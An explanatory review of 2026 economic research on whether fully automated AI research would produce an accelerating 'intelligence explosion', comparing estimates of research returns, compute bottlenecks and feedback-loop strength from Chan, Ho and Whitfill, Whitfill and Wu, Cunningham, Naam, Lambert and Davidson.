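Once AI does all the research, progress will accelerate only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software efficiency by existing estimates of how much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year. They then started from a broad guess for r and updated it statistically with these data to get a range of plausible values.

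Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values well below 1.

The data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. Counting only a field's own papers leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas were borrowed. If the number of those researchers grew more slowly than the number in the field itself, the true r is higher than the estimate.

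The estimates could also be wrong in either direction for other reasons. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower on a fixed supply of chips if some software advances, like the transformer, helped mainly because training runs were getting larger. But most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill used a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, and compute's share would be higher if only research staff's salaries were counted. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

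That value assumes that computing power for research keeps growing along with labour. If computing power stays fixed and only AI labour grows, the effective value of r falls to a third of that, because labour has a one-third weight. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and the one based on OpenAI becomes about 0.3. The same historical data therefore imply an explosion if research needs only AI labour, but a slowdown if computing power has two-thirds of the weight.

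### How progress could become ten times as fast

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, the exponent on research labour (λ) is 1.40 and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) is 1.01. The percentage growth rate of efficiency then rises with efficiency to the power λ − β, or 0.39.

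Each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long training efficiency takes to double at present. After roughly eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

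The value of λ is suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, although some of them would presumably duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them, as the second row below shows:

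| Assumption | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| Same r, but λ is 0.6 | 89% | About 3 years | About a millionfold |
| Central estimates, with labour given one-third of the weight | 146% | Never | – |

If λ is 0.6, software would have to become about a million times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast. Software efficiency might reach a limit long before that.

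The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. If expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than today's, the initial jump could be large.

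All of this depends on full automation, which has not happened. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could slow or stop the feedback: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are. The estimates of r deal only with the first.

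A shortage of data may matter least for AI research itself. Much less is known about tasks that resist automation. A few of them could hold up everything else, but Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks would do this or how much they would matter.

Slow processes such as large training runs are a problem for the 17-month calculation. A large run can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks. Later gains would therefore have to come without a full training run of today's length. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training, and more efficient methods shorten training runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

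The equation itself may also be wrong for such rapid change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual model predicts an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. But economists developed the model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress immediately, even though some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the existing quality of software limits what extra researchers can achieve at any one time. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the returns harder to estimate.

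### Whether labour can replace research compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Researchers might do so by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a large amount of computing power, extra researchers would end up waiting for chips.

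Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. If the company then uses twice as much computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If it uses more than that, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If it uses less, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other adds to output.

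The elasticity changes what an explosion on fixed research compute requires:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research input is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

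The study's data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. Staff numbers came from a business database. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of computing power, the study used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using.

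The basic model has two inputs, labour and the total amount of research compute. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so halving the relative price of computing power would lead a company to use about six times as much per employee. On this evidence, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and a lack of chips would not prevent an explosion.

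Their other model counts experiments instead of computing operations. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, so it divides research compute by the computing power used in a leading training run. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while leading training runs become a hundred times larger, each near-full-size experiment costs ten times as much. As these experiments became more expensive relative to staff, the companies spent more on computing power relative to wages, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

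The models give different results because they account differently for the falling price per operation. Research compute became cheaper in the basic model, but each useful unit of it became more expensive in the model with near-full-size experiments. The data are insufficient to determine which description is right.

A weakness in the data affects the experiment-based model most. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant, although that number is one of the inputs the model is supposed to explain. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which final training runs used about 10 per cent of research and development compute and experiments used the rest.

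### How much a shortage of chips would allow

An elasticity below 1 rules out unlimited acceleration unless ideas get easier to find, but it may still allow a large one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, considers an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make progress only about 30 times as fast. The same formula gives the ceiling for other elasticities, if labour and computing power start out equally important and twice the research effort doubles the pace:

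| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speedup from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |

Values of 0.83 and 0.5 therefore have very different practical consequences, although both count as a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are much too imprecise to distinguish between the two values.

In Whitfill and Wu's experiment-based model, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of near-full-size experiments that can be run, because better algorithms make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same proportion. AI could loosen this limit if it became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind with scaling laws.

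Small experiments may be a poor guide to the most valuable advances. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and check. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which each algorithmic improvement works only if training compute has grown to match it. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however many new algorithms AI discovered.

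However, researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because they had more computing power every year and looked for ways to use it. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Past progress can't show how many of these methods exist, since developers had less reason to look for them.

### A rough calibration of the whole loop

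Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop as it exists now, before full automation. The loop's strength is the product of the three quantities described earlier: the returns to research effort, the effect of AI's capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute went with a gain of about 15 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient.

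The estimate uses a value of 1 for the returns to research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs each roughly tripled every year. At that value, a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

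To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave little benefit at that time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is then a little under 0.6, so each point of progress leads to slightly more than half a point of further progress, and the effect fades.

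Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken roughly a twelvefold increase in research effort. The twelvefold gain in the October staff polls was in people's own speed, with newer, higher-scoring models, so it doesn't show that the loop had reached the threshold.

The economists acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An average over 16 points may still understate the value of the latest point, since a more capable model can take over work that earlier models could not do. The economists expect the gain per point to be rising. Two of them described the calibration in a METR note as "very loose" and a first draft.

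Extra spending on today's AI agents also appears to stop helping quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human researchers could keep finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. If this holds for other research tasks, running more copies of an agent adds much less than making the agent more capable.

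### Adding hardware and money

The estimates so far assume a fixed supply of chips. But AI could also speed up chip design, and the income it earns could pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of better technology and higher output in one model. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined effects outweigh diminishing returns.

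In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, economic feedback has to supply only a little over 0.4 to bring the total above 1. In the monetary version in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

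Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The equations reached a mathematical singularity within six years. This result held even when there were tasks AI could not yet do, provided their automation advanced fast enough.

In the simulation, a modest amount of automation outside software can have a large effect. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, and its result depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks, a rate nobody has measured. Feedback through hardware also has to wait for factories, power supplies and planning decisions. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

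### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). This puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and accepts that forecasters have often underestimated it.

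Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the strength of the loop that can give numbers this low. It multiplies two quantities. One is the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. The other is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. From somewhat dated studies, they estimate that a gain of one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. With their other figures, the strength of the loop would be:

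| Share of research spending used to run AI | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 to 1.6 |

At a share of 10 per cent, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is also Naam's range. At 50 per cent, it could be close to the threshold. AI companies don't publish this share, but it seems to be changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A correct measurement of today's loop could therefore still be a poor forecast for a company where AI does most of the research.

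Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which weakens that argument, although a single doubling is far from a runaway process. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, was undecided and thought the case relied on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the debate matters in practice, since AI may become superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

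### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In his essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert forecasts roughly linear progress because of several kinds of friction. He argues that AI is good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many methods work together without damaging the rest of the model. He gives the earlier example of automated searches for better network designs and training settings, which attracted great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

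Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents would achieve much more than dozens. A researcher may be able to direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents running on similar models also tend to produce similar solutions, and people would still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

The METR experiment in which agents soon ran out of improvements supports Lambert's view that extra agents bring diminishing returns. His point about thinking of tasks is weaker if AI systems can direct other AI systems. Jaffe and Sherburn's October comparison doesn't address his objection about balancing many goals at once, because Claude Opus 5.5 had a single clear score to improve on each task.

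Friction also weakens a loop without necessarily bringing it below the threshold. If perfect adoption would give a strength of 1.4, losing a fifth of the benefit would reduce it to about 1.1, and losing half would reduce it to 0.7. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size.

### What METR's findings changed

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had thought. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

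Davidson divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He thinks the evidence for the first stage has become much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability led to a large rise in useful labour.

At the second stage, Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast although its computing power was not growing any faster. Davidson argues that this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. The speedup would also contradict a literal reading of Whitfill and Wu's elasticity estimate of −0.10. But if labour and computing power were equally important at the start, extra labour could double the pace of progress at any elasticity of 0.5 or more, and some of those values would stop the acceleration soon afterwards.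 Davidson agrees that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

For the third stage, he argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should instead conclude that research effort brings larger returns than expected. That does not always follow, because some other explanations discussed earlier, such as a one-time increase in model size, would not make later research more productive.

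Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thinks society is not ready for that.

### The parameter behind the disagreement

Put on the same scale, the estimates differ partly because they describe different situations:

| Estimate | Situation | Strength of the loop |
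|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all the research, and computing power is no obstacle | About 1.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | AI does all the research, and fixed computing power has two-thirds of the weight | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Early 2025 to mid-2026 | A little under 0.6 |
| Naam | Late 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Naam's low figure and Chan and colleagues' high one could both be right, because the loop should get stronger as AI does more of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

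The main disagreement is about how much total research effort rises when AI becomes more capable but research compute stays fixed. Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. Lambert expects narrow skills and poorly coordinated agents to keep the increase small. Davidson thinks the increase has recently been larger than he expected, but that a shortage of chips could still reduce it. Differences over r matter less, because estimates of r differ by less than a factor of two, while estimates of how research effort responds to better AI differ by a factor of five or more. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates go up to 1.9.
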